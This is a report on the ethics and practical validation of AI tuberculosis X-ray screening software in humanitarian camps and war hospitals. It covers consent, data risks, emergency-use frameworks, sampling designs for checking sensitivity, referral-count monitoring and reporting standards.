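A crisis can also become a testing ground. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) warns of "ethics dumping", in which researchers go to poorer countries to do studies that would not pass review at home. AI products can reach the market within 12 months of the research behind them, and private companies might not submit their studies to an ethics committee. A company could also use images of malnourished or wounded patients to improve a product it then sells mainly to hospitals elsewhere.

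In *A Médecins Sans Frontières Ethics Framework for Humanitarian Innovation*, Sheather, Jobanputra and colleagues (2016) ask innovators to ensure that the people who bear the risk also stand to benefit. If a project succeeds, the communities that took part should keep access to the product. A three-year licence that nobody can afford to renew would not meet that requirement.

Evidence from rich countries can also make early use look safer than it is. Alkhalil and colleagues support their case for AI with an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deaths from severe sepsis fell by almost 10% after a US company installed the system in 173 hospitals. But it depends on continuous patient monitoring, and technicians ran most of the Syrian intensive-care units that doctors abroad were supporting. The Syrian American Medical Society, which organised that support,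 had not added AI to it by 2024 because of the risks and a lack of capacity.

### What the software replaces and what its score leads to

Both cases are right about some uses. The table applies them to six.

| What staff would do without the software | What the output leads to | Start before local validation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms and test everyone who has them | Extra sputum tests for people without symptoms | Yes, if there are enough tests |
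| Ask about symptoms, but with too few tests for everyone who has them | Sputum tests for the highest scorers first | Yes, if staff can override the score |
| Have an overworked reader look at the X-rays | Sputum tests | Only alongside the reader |
| Have a clinician decide without Xpert | Six months of treatment | Not on the score alone |
| Let people work, travel or enter a shelter | Refusal on the basis of the score | No |
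| Treat the wounded without a specialist | Advice that staff act on at once | Only after a trial in which nobody acts on the advice |

In the first row, the software can only add cases, because the people it misses would not have had a test anyway. In the second, staff have to ration tests, and using a score is probably fairer than following the order of the queue. The software becomes dangerous when a programme that could test everyone with symptoms stops doing so because the software has cleared some of them.

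If a hospital has someone who can read X-rays, the argument that the software is better than nothing no longer applies. The hospital can also check the software by having it and the reader assess the same X-rays for a few weeks, and testing anyone either of them flags. So the hospitals best able to check the software before using it also lose the least by waiting.

Using a score to exclude people is much harder to defend. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, 86% of the people an employer or shelter turned away for a high score would not have tuberculosis. Isolation, which MSF uses for likely cases at Batangafo, is easier to justify because it lasts only until the sputum result. But people in isolation should wait apart from confirmed patients, who could infect those without tuberculosis.

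Language-model assistants are a harder case. *AI is already in the theatre of war* (Prigg, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a small hospital in Idlib, Syria, with no surgeon on site. Staff faced a woman in obstructed labour, a man with severe abdominal bleeding and a child who needed an amputation, all at the same time. Both intensive-care beds were full, and they had to consider whether to withdraw life support from one patient. Wrong advice here could kill within minutes, and no laboratory test could correct it.

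Prigg and colleagues favour such assistants but would introduce them in stages, starting with simulations. In the next stage, "silent deployment", clinicians decide without seeing the assistant's answers, and evaluators later compare those answers with the clinicians' decisions. Wider use would require error limits set in advance and an independent review. Patients in the silent stage miss advice that might have helped them. The silent stage is still justified when a wrong answer could cause irreversible harm, but much less so when the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary sputum test.

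### Is "better than nothing" enough?

Humanitarian writers disagree about whether using a flawed tool is justified when the alternative is poor. In *How AI learns, and what it misses*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Haas (2025) argues that organisations should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, since human services in crises also suffer from errors and missing expertise. Her example is Meditron, a medical language model that the ICRC was considering. She argues that it may be imperfect but still give doctors better access to medical knowledge than they have now.

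But Haas wants buyers to examine a model's training and test data, and to reject even an advanced model if it doesn't fit their work. Training data often overrepresent well-connected places and those that attract donors, and a test set with the same gaps hides the problem. For tuberculosis software, her advice supports asking the supplier how many people in its test data had HIV, severe malnutrition or earlier tuberculosis.

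Vinck and Pham, of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, set conditions that apply no matter how bad the alternative is. When an AI system's output determines who gets assistance, people must be able to appeal, and a human must have clear authority to reverse the decision. That person must also understand the system's limits and be able to see the records. Without effective safeguards, they argue, organisations should not use the system in most cases.

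The software needs an appeals process more than a symptom checklist does, although both can deny people tests, because a patient can dispute a checklist by mentioning a cough but can't dispute a score of 38. Vinck and Pham write mainly about aid decisions and the analysis of interviews, but a sputum test is also a form of assistance, so their condition applies here. Meeting it would take few resources. Anyone who still felt ill could ask for a test whatever their score, and a nurse could order it. A laboratory that runs 30 tests a day could reserve two or three for such requests.

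An appeal also needs someone in charge. Alkhalil and colleagues argue that a government fighting in the war can't be responsible for the safety of AI tools in the areas it has lost. They would give that task to local health authorities, such as the health directorates in north-west Syria, with non-governmental organisations as observers.

### Rules for unproven treatments

WHO drew up its emergency framework during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when the disease was killing a very large share of patients and had no proven treatment. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, which allows doctors to use an unproven drug outside a trial if they meet 12 conditions. According to the paper, the framework doesn't yet cover diagnostic tools, and extending it to them may require special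 considerations. It therefore applies to software only by analogy.

Part of the analogy is helpful. Mastroleo and colleagues define an intervention by both the product and how doctors use it, so aspirin for a headache and aspirin to prevent a heart attack are two interventions. By the same reasoning, software that WHO approved for adults becomes an unproven intervention when a programme uses it on children, and arguably on severely malnourished adults. The next table applies seven of the 12 conditions to tuberculosis software.

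| Condition | Would tuberculosis software in a crisis meet it? |
|---|---|
| An authority has declared a public health emergency that the product addresses | Seldom, since tuberculosis is rarely the reason for such a declaration |
| No satisfactory proven alternative exists | Yes, where nobody can read X-rays and tests are short |
| Research can't start immediately | Partly, because a small random check usually can |
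| Evidence suggests that the benefits outweigh the risks | Yes, for a WHO-approved product used on adults before a sputum test |
| A health authority and an ethics committee approve | Often not, where the state has collapsed |
| Each person gives informed consent | Possibly, though people who depend on aid may feel unable to refuse |
| Someone monitors and shares the results | It could, but few programmes publish enough |

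Most programmes would fail a strict reading of the framework, but that doesn't make them unethical, since screening adults with a product WHO has approved is closer to ordinary care than to giving an experimental Ebola drug. Two of the framework's rules would still suit software well. Emergency use must have a time limit and a plan for ending it, and health workers must not relabel it as "quality improvement" to avoid oversight. Mastroleo and colleagues also warn that a product becomes harder to evaluate once it is widely used, which may already have happened with tuberculosis software.

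The framework is complex and not well known, even though ethics committees have to apply it, according to Epidemic Ethics (2022). Schaefer (2024) criticises its attempt to find a middle ground between the ethics of care and the ethics of research.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, is stricter. Reiter (2024) compared the old and new texts and shows that the 2024 revision added a paragraph on public health emergencies, under which researchers must uphold all the Declaration's principles even when they need new knowledge urgently. This rules out a weaker standard for studies in a camp. But the Declaration governs research, and buying software and using it on patients doesn't normally count as research.

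WHO classes studies of an AI diagnostic tool's safety and effectiveness as health research. A programme that installs the software and checks nothing may therefore never face an ethics committee, while one that wants to check it by testing people with low scores may have to wait for approval. This gives programmes an incentive not to check.

MSF has partly solved this problem. MSF says its medical directors can take responsibility for studies of routinely collected data that don't identify patients, though local review may still be necessary. Batangafo's hospital could probably count its missed cases under that rule. Extra sputum tests for patients with low scores would be new data collection and would probably need full review. But MSF's ethics board already approves some emergency protocols in advance, and a standard protocol for random checks could be ready before the next crisis.

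Sheather and colleagues wrote their framework for projects that don't directly involve patients or their data, so it doesn't replace this review. They treat rigorous evaluation as a moral obligation for every project. When they applied the framework to an MSF trial of drones for carrying sputum samples in Papua New Guinea, they found that the team had not collected data systematically and that there was too little information to judge whether it had handled the ethical issues properly.

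### Consent when people depend on aid

Under WHO's emergency framework, health workers must obtain consent and tell patients that scientists are uncertain about the product. For tuberculosis software, they could explain in three sentences that a computer will read the X-ray, that nobody has yet measured how often it is wrong locally, and that anyone who still feels ill should come back.

It is easier to inform people than to make sure they can refuse, because those who rely on an aid organisation for food and shelter may agree to anything its staff propose. It would help to offer a sputum test to people with symptoms who refuse the X-ray, and to keep screening separate from registration for food. Staff should also ask separately whether a company may reuse the image, because consent to diagnosis does not cover reuse.

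Consent matters even when the software needs no new X-ray. WHO cites using AI to find people with undiagnosed tuberculosis, without their consent, as an example of possible misuse. A war hospital could run the software on every chest X-ray it takes, including those taken for bullet wounds. It would have good reason to, because one infectious patient can endanger a whole ward. But tuberculosis carries stigma, so staff should explain this second use when they take the X-ray, or ask a relative if the patient is unconscious.

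### Health data as a danger to patients

Besides diagnoses, a tuberculosis register can show where patients sleep, who lives with them and when they will next visit the clinic. Alkhalil and colleagues warn that attackers could steal or alter the records of particular people, which could lead to harassment, persecution or murder. In Syria, rival authorities ran two disease-surveillance systems and three health information systems in parallel, and could manipulate the figures to gain legitimacy or funding.

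Technical safeguards give only partial protection. Encryption protects stored and transmitted data, but Vinck and Pham point out that AI models still have to work on readable data. Removing names doesn't prevent harmful conclusions about a whole community either. For example, a table of cases by camp section could stigmatise the ethnic group living in one section. Prigg and colleagues advise designers to assume that someone may seize the device, and to store as little identifying information as possible. Kreutzer (2025) reports that humanitarian data protection guidelines don't adequately address the risks of AI.

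These dangers limit how much follow-up a programme should attempt. Patients on treatment are already on a register because staff have to find them again over six months, but the people the software clears are not. In the earlier example of 10,000 people screened, following up all the low scorers would mean recording the names and locations of 6,700 people, nearly all of whom need no further care.

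Testing sputum from a random sample of people on the same day avoids most of this. Staff need only a number that links the score to the result, and they can destroy the link to the person once they have passed on the result and arranged any treatment. Unlike the researchers in Khayelitsha, who learned over several years who fell ill later, the programme would miss later cases. Telling everyone to return if they keep coughing would find some of those cases without creating a list.

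## How can a crisis programme validate software with the means it has?

A programme with one X-ray unit, one GeneXpert machine and no researcher can find out whether its software is badly wrong, but not whether it finds 85% or 90% of cases. The programme needs about 240 sputum tests beyond its routine ones, two months and a paper form. The procedure combines WHO's calibration study, MSF's method from Manila and ordinary sampling arithmetic. No crisis programme appears to have published results from the full procedure.

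The examples use an imaginary camp team that X-rays 80 people a day, 20 days a month, and refers a quarter of them for Xpert. Of the people X-rayed, 4.3% have tuberculosis, the same as the screening yield in Tondo, Manila.

### Checking that the evidence covers the software

Staff can start by recording the software's exact version, its release date and the model of the X-ray unit, then asking the supplier for accuracy results on that version. This takes an afternoon. Makers should have the results, because WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), the draft specification for prequalification, requires a version and release date for every algorithm. Results for an older version are weak evidence. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

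The team then compares its patients and images with those in the evidence. People under 15 and anyone whose X-ray exists only on film fall outside WHO's recommendation. According to the draft specification, the software may also not work properly in people with conditions such as extreme obesity or a severely deformed chest. A war hospital could reasonably add chest wounds, drains and recent chest surgery to this list. These patients need a clinician or a sputum test whatever their score.

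### Running the software silently

Next, the team runs the software without letting it affect anyone's care. MSF did this in Tondo with 641 stored X-rays. A camp without stored X-rays can score current patients instead, while staff refer people as before and don't see the scores until the end of the day. Four days would give 320 scores, enough to estimate the share of people above any threshold to within about five percentage points.

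The silent run also shows how many images get no score. Staff can submit a side view, a blurred image and a child's X-ray to see whether the software rejects or scores them.

The team should keep about 50 of these images as a fixed test set and rerun them every month. An unchanged version should give each image the same score as before, so a different score means the software or its settings have changed. The team can do this check without diagnoses or an internet connection.

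If the hospital has X-rays from patients with confirmed tuberculosis, the team can score those too. According to *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, WHO's toolkit, a study can combine stored cases with newly recruited people who don't have the disease. But staff must have found the stored cases without the software, because if a high score was the reason for the sputum test, every stored case will have a high score. Hospital patients are also sicker than people in a camp, so a good result is only weak evidence that the software will work in the camp. A bad result is more informative, because software that misses a third of hospital patients will probably miss a larger share in the camp.

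### How many people to test

The team can now set a first threshold at the score at which it would refer as many people as the laboratory can test because, unlike MSF in Tondo, it has no radiologists' referral rate to match. Finding out how many ill people score below that threshold is harder.

The 138 confirmed cases in WHO's calibration study are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points. Finding that many would require testing about 3,200 people at Tondo's yield, or 27,600 where only 0.5% are ill. A laboratory that runs 30 tests a day would need more than five months to test 3,200 people, but three similar sites could share the work and finish in under two.

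Regulators need larger studies because they ask whether the software is as good as a human reader. WHO's draft recommends 15,350 people for a screening study, which is enough only if the software's sensitivity is almost equal to the reader's. The draft says software is unlikely to keep that sensitivity in real use, because thresholds drift. If the study allows for a five-point loss in sensitivity, the sample rises to 41,900. A camp has no radiologists to compare the software with, and it mainly needs to know how many cases the software misses.

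The table shows what the camp team could learn with a tenth of the extra tests, assuming the software finds 90% of cases.

| Design | People X-rayed | Xpert tests | Tests beyond routine referrals | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,400 | Sensitivity to within about 5 points |
| Test everyone, but stop after a tenth as many people | 320 | 320 | 240 | 13 of 14 cases flagged, so sensitivity is between 66% and almost 100% |
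| Test everyone flagged and one in ten of the others | 3,200 | 1,040 | 240 | One case among the 240, so sensitivity is between 69% and almost 100% |

The two cheaper designs are about equally precise, because in both the uncertainty comes mainly from the few cases among the low scorers. Testing one in ten low scorers is easier to run. It adds six samples a day to the usual 20, which is within a laboratory's capacity of 30, while testing everyone would send it 80. It also covers patients from 40 working days instead of only the first week.

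Either design would reveal very poor software. If the software flagged only seven of the 14 cases in the small study, its sensitivity would almost certainly be below 80%. The small study would also measure specificity to within about five points, because about 300 of the 320 people would be healthy.

Where only 0.5% of people are ill, testing an extra 240 low scorers gives little information about how many cases the software misses. If its sensitivity were 90%, about one low scorer in 1,500 would have tuberculosis, and a sample of 240 would contain no cases about 85% of the time. Software that missed twice as many cases as it found could also produce a sample with no cases. A programme like this has to pool its data with others or accept that it doesn't know the software's sensitivity.

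### Choosing the people at random

Staff can choose whom to test before anyone sees a score. If everyone whose registration number ends in 7 gives sputum, whatever their score, the programme tests one in ten low scorers and staff cannot favour people who look ill. People should know that the test is meant to check the software and that they can refuse it.

Some healthy people can't cough up sputum. Sung and colleagues got a sample from 90% of the people they asked in Uganda, but only 60% of the household contacts in Macpherson and colleagues' study could produce one unaided. The team might have to ask between 270 and 400 people to get 240 results. It should record people who couldn't produce a sample as a separate group, not as negative.

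Even a good result measures only sensitivity against a single Xpert test, which misses many cases. In the household contacts, the software found 71–86% of the cases that a routine Xpert would have confirmed, depending on the product, and 57–87% of all the cases the researchers found with more intensive testing.

### Pooling several sites

If ten programmes each tested 240 low scorers, together they would do as many extra tests as the full study. They would find about 14 cases among those 2,400 people and could estimate sensitivity at between 84% and 94%.

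The toolkit allows a study to use several sites if they have the same kind of population and setting, and calls for separate studies if they differ significantly. Ten camps that screen everyone could pool their results, but a camp should not pool its results with those of a hospital ward. The sites also need the same software version and, ideally, the same model of X-ray unit. Their thresholds can differ, as long as each site records the actual scores and the share of low scorers it tested.

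A pooled figure can hide a site where the software does badly. If nine sites had a sensitivity of 90% and the tenth had 50%, the average would be 86%. But the tenth site would find about seven cases among its 240 low scorers, while each of the others would find one or two. The partners should therefore publish each site's counts beside the total.

Pooling is also the only realistic way to study groups such as severely malnourished adults. If they made up one in ten people with tuberculosis, a programme would have to screen about 32,000 people at Tondo's yield to find 138 cases among them.

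### Watching the daily referrals

After the software starts to decide who is tested, the cheapest warning sign is the number of people it refers each day. Some variation is due to chance, and the normal range follows from the number X-rayed (n) and the usual share referred (p):

normal range = n × p ± 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 80 people and a usual share of 25%, the team expects 20 referrals, and the formula gives 20 ± 11.6. A day with fewer than 9 or more than 31 is therefore a warning. Chance alone would produce such a day about three times in a thousand. Someone can work out the ranges once and print them on the form, such as 5 to 25 referrals for 60 people and 13 to 37 for 100. Actual counts will vary somewhat more than this, because a team that moves around the camp meets different people each day. A warning is a reason to look for a cause before deciding whether to stop.

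The rule catches large changes quickly. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the software on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, a stable setting. At the same threshold, the newer version flagged 79% of people and the older one 58%. A team used to the older version would expect about 46 referrals among 80 people, with a normal range of 34 to 59. After the update it would get about 63, and most days would trigger the warning.

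Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the share of people referred rose from 25% to 30%, the daily rule would typically take about a month to flag it. A monthly total works better for small changes. Out of 1,600 people, the team expects 400 referrals, with a normal range of 349 to 451, and a rise to 30% would give about 480.

The number of referrals barely changes when the software misses more cases, because so few of the people referred are ill. Of the 1,600 people X-rayed in a month, about 69 have tuberculosis. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, referrals would drop only from 400 to about 372, well within the normal range. Positive Xpert results would drop from 62 to 34, just outside their normal range of 39 to 85. But if sensitivity fell to 75%, there would still be about 52 positive results, and both counts would stay within their normal ranges. The team therefore needs to keep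 testing a few people with low scores for as long as it uses the software.

Reading the three measures together helps to identify the fault.

| What has changed | Daily referrals | Share of referred people who test positive | Cases among randomly tested low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update or new X-ray unit raises all scores | Rise | Falls | Fewer |
| An update or new X-ray unit lowers all scores | Fall | Rises | More |
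| New arrivals have more scarred lungs | Rise | Falls | Little change |
| New arrivals have disease that hardly shows on an X-ray | Little change | Little change | More |
| The laboratory starts to miss cases | No change | Falls | Fewer |

### When to stop and when to start again

A stopping rule works best if the team agrees on it before seeing any results. In the camp example, software with 90% sensitivity would miss one or two cases among the 240 low scorers. The team could decide to stop relying on the software if they find five missed cases. Software with 90% sensitivity would trigger that rule by chance about once in 70 checks. Software that found half of the cases would trigger it about four times in five, but software that found 70% would trigger it only about two times in five. A stricter rule would catch more bad software but also stop more good software.

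When the team stops, it should go back to testing people with symptoms and keep recording the scores silently. If most of the missed cases scored just below the threshold, lowering it may be enough. If they scored close to zero, no workable threshold would have found them, and the programme needs another product or another way to screen that group.

Four events call for a new check even if the daily numbers look normal.

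| Event | What to do at once | Before relying on the scores again |
|---|---|---|
| Many newly displaced people arrive | Record them as a separate group | Compare their scores with earlier patients' and start a new random sample |
| A new or repaired X-ray unit | Return to referral by symptoms and score the images silently | Find the threshold that refers the usual share of people, then test low scorers |
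| A software update | Stay on the old version if possible | Rerun the fixed test set, reset the threshold, then test low scorers |
| Xpert supplies run out | Stop treating a high score as a reason for a test that doesn't exist | Confirm that tests are arriving and first test the high scorers who are still waiting |

Codlin and colleagues also measured what happens if a programme leaves its threshold unchanged after a software update. The older version found 90% of cases at a threshold of 0.217. The newer one needed a threshold of 0.480 to find the same share, and required about 4% more tests than the old version. With the threshold left at 0.217, the newer version required 36% more tests and found 270 cases instead of 253. A programme with spare tests might prefer to keep the old threshold, but it should know how this changes the number of tests and cases found before deciding.

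Running out of Xpert cartridges is the easiest event to foresee. Boyd, O'Son and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Tool for Tuberculosis Programs among Refugee and Other Populations*, set a month's supply as the minimum stock and ask about any interruption of more than 24 hours in the previous three months. A CAD programme could adopt both figures and plan its pause when stock falls below a month's supply.

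### What to write down

MSF's Tondo team recorded its data on paper forms and later typed them into a database, according to Min. A camp could do the same with one line per person. Staff would write the software version, X-ray unit and threshold at the top of each page and start a new page whenever one of them changed.

| Entry for each person | Why the programme needs it |
|---|---|
| Number and date, without a name | To link the score to the sputum result |
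| Age group: under 15, 15–54, 55 or over | To exclude children and compare older adults |
| Earlier tuberculosis treatment, yes or no | Scars raise the score |
| Any symptoms, yes or no | To see whom the software adds |
| Score, or "no score" | To test other thresholds later |
| Reason for the test: score, symptoms, staff decision, random choice or no test | To calculate sensitivity correctly |
| Xpert result: positive, negative, invalid or no sputum | To count cases and failed tests |

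WHO's toolkit has a similar list. Its data file requires a patient number, a score and a test result, with optional columns for age, earlier tuberculosis, HIV, diabetes and smoking. It has no column for the reason for the test, because everyone in a WHO study is tested. A programme that tests only some people needs that column to correct for those it didn't test. The file also has no column for the software version or X-ray unit. HIV status would be useful for analysis, but it is dangerous on a sheet that an armed group might seize, so a camp should leave it in the clinical record.

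The toolkit's online calculator needs an internet connection, but a clerk can work out referral rates and the sensitivity estimate from these entries with a pocket calculator.

### The CDC's evaluation tool

The closest existing instrument for crises is the checklist by Boyd and colleagues, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the International Rescue Committee. The CDC first produced it in 2009. The 2026 version has about 160 items on laboratory work, health education, treatment and management. Two evaluators can complete it in an eight-hour day, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. A site that scores above 85% can wait 12 to 18 months for its next full assessment, and one that scores below 60% should have another within six months.

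The laboratory part is directly useful for validation, because checking the software against Xpert tests works only if those tests are reliable. It covers power supply, storage temperature, kit expiry dates and participation in an external quality scheme. Evaluators also check whether more than 90% of 20 randomly chosen Xpert results from the previous month came back within 24 hours.

No item covers reading X-rays or using software. Imaging appears only as something a health worker may order or refer a patient for, and camp registration involves questions about symptoms. Evaluators could add a few items on whether staff know the software version and threshold, how many images got no score, and when someone last tested a sample of people with low scores. They would need to ask about these more often than every 12 to 18 months, because the software may change sooner.

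Some of the management items are written for an established programme. Evaluators check that patient registers have no systematic gaps, and that in each of the last four quarters at least 90% of patients completed treatment successfully and fewer than 10% were lost to follow-up. A camp that opened three months ago does not have these figures. The evaluator of the treatment part should be a tuberculosis clinician, and the camp may not have one.

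The scoring has a weakness too, because items that the evaluators couldn't assess don't count towards the possible total. A site where they saw only half the work can still score as excellent. But Boyd and colleagues allow remote assessment where insecurity prevents a visit, and advise correcting a critical failure, such as running out of drugs, within one to two months whatever the overall score.

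### Reporting standards

DECIDE-AI and STARD-AI are checklists for writing up studies. They help readers judge a study, but a badly designed study can still meet every item on either one.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) applies to accuracy studies such as the test of low scorers. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists what STARD-AI adds to the older STARD standard, including where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the images were prepared and how the developers built the algorithm. A camp can describe its own patients and sputum tests, but only the supplier can describe the training data and the algorithm, so the programme would have to obtain that information when it buys the software.

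*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires the title or abstract to include at least one measure of accuracy. A small programme should give the range there as well, because "Sensitivity 93%" from 14 cases would mislead anyone who read no further.

*Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first use of an AI system in live care. It suits the weeks after the silent run, when staff begin to act on the scores. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*. A nurse in charge could answer several of them in a few lines, such as which patients the software is for, who uses it and what happened to patients before it arrived. Others are written for a research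 team, such as the request for any study protocol and registration. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also lists the evaluation of human factors, meaning how people work with the software, as one of DECIDE-AI's four main concerns. MSF could study that in Tondo because it had interviewers and months in which to do it.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the AI items make STARD-AI longer, which may discourage people from using it, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors. A one-page report would be more realistic for a programme without a researcher. It could give the software version, X-ray unit and threshold, how many people were X-rayed, flagged and tested, how many tested positive in each group, and how staff chose which low scorers to test. A researcher elsewhere could then calculate sensitivity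 and its margin of error, which nobody can do for most crisis programmes that have published results.

### Who could pay

At $13 a test, the 240 extra Xpert tests cost $3,120. The camp in the example would refer about 4,800 people a year, at a cost of $62,400, so one check a year would add 5% to its spending on tests. The silent run, the fixed test set and the daily count require only staff time.

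The simplest way to fund the check is as a separate budget line in the grant that already pays for the cartridges. Suppliers could contribute free tests or a second licence for silent runs, provided that someone else chooses the patients and analyses the results.

Pooling needs a different kind of funder, because no single site benefits enough to pay for a shared database and a part-time statistician. Governments have paid for common tools before, as the United States, the Netherlands and Russia did for WHO's toolkit. Where the national tuberculosis programme still functions, it would be the natural host for the data. Elsewhere a UN agency or an aid organisation with its own researchers, such as MSF, could host them, though an organisation that runs some of the sites should let an outsider check the analysis.
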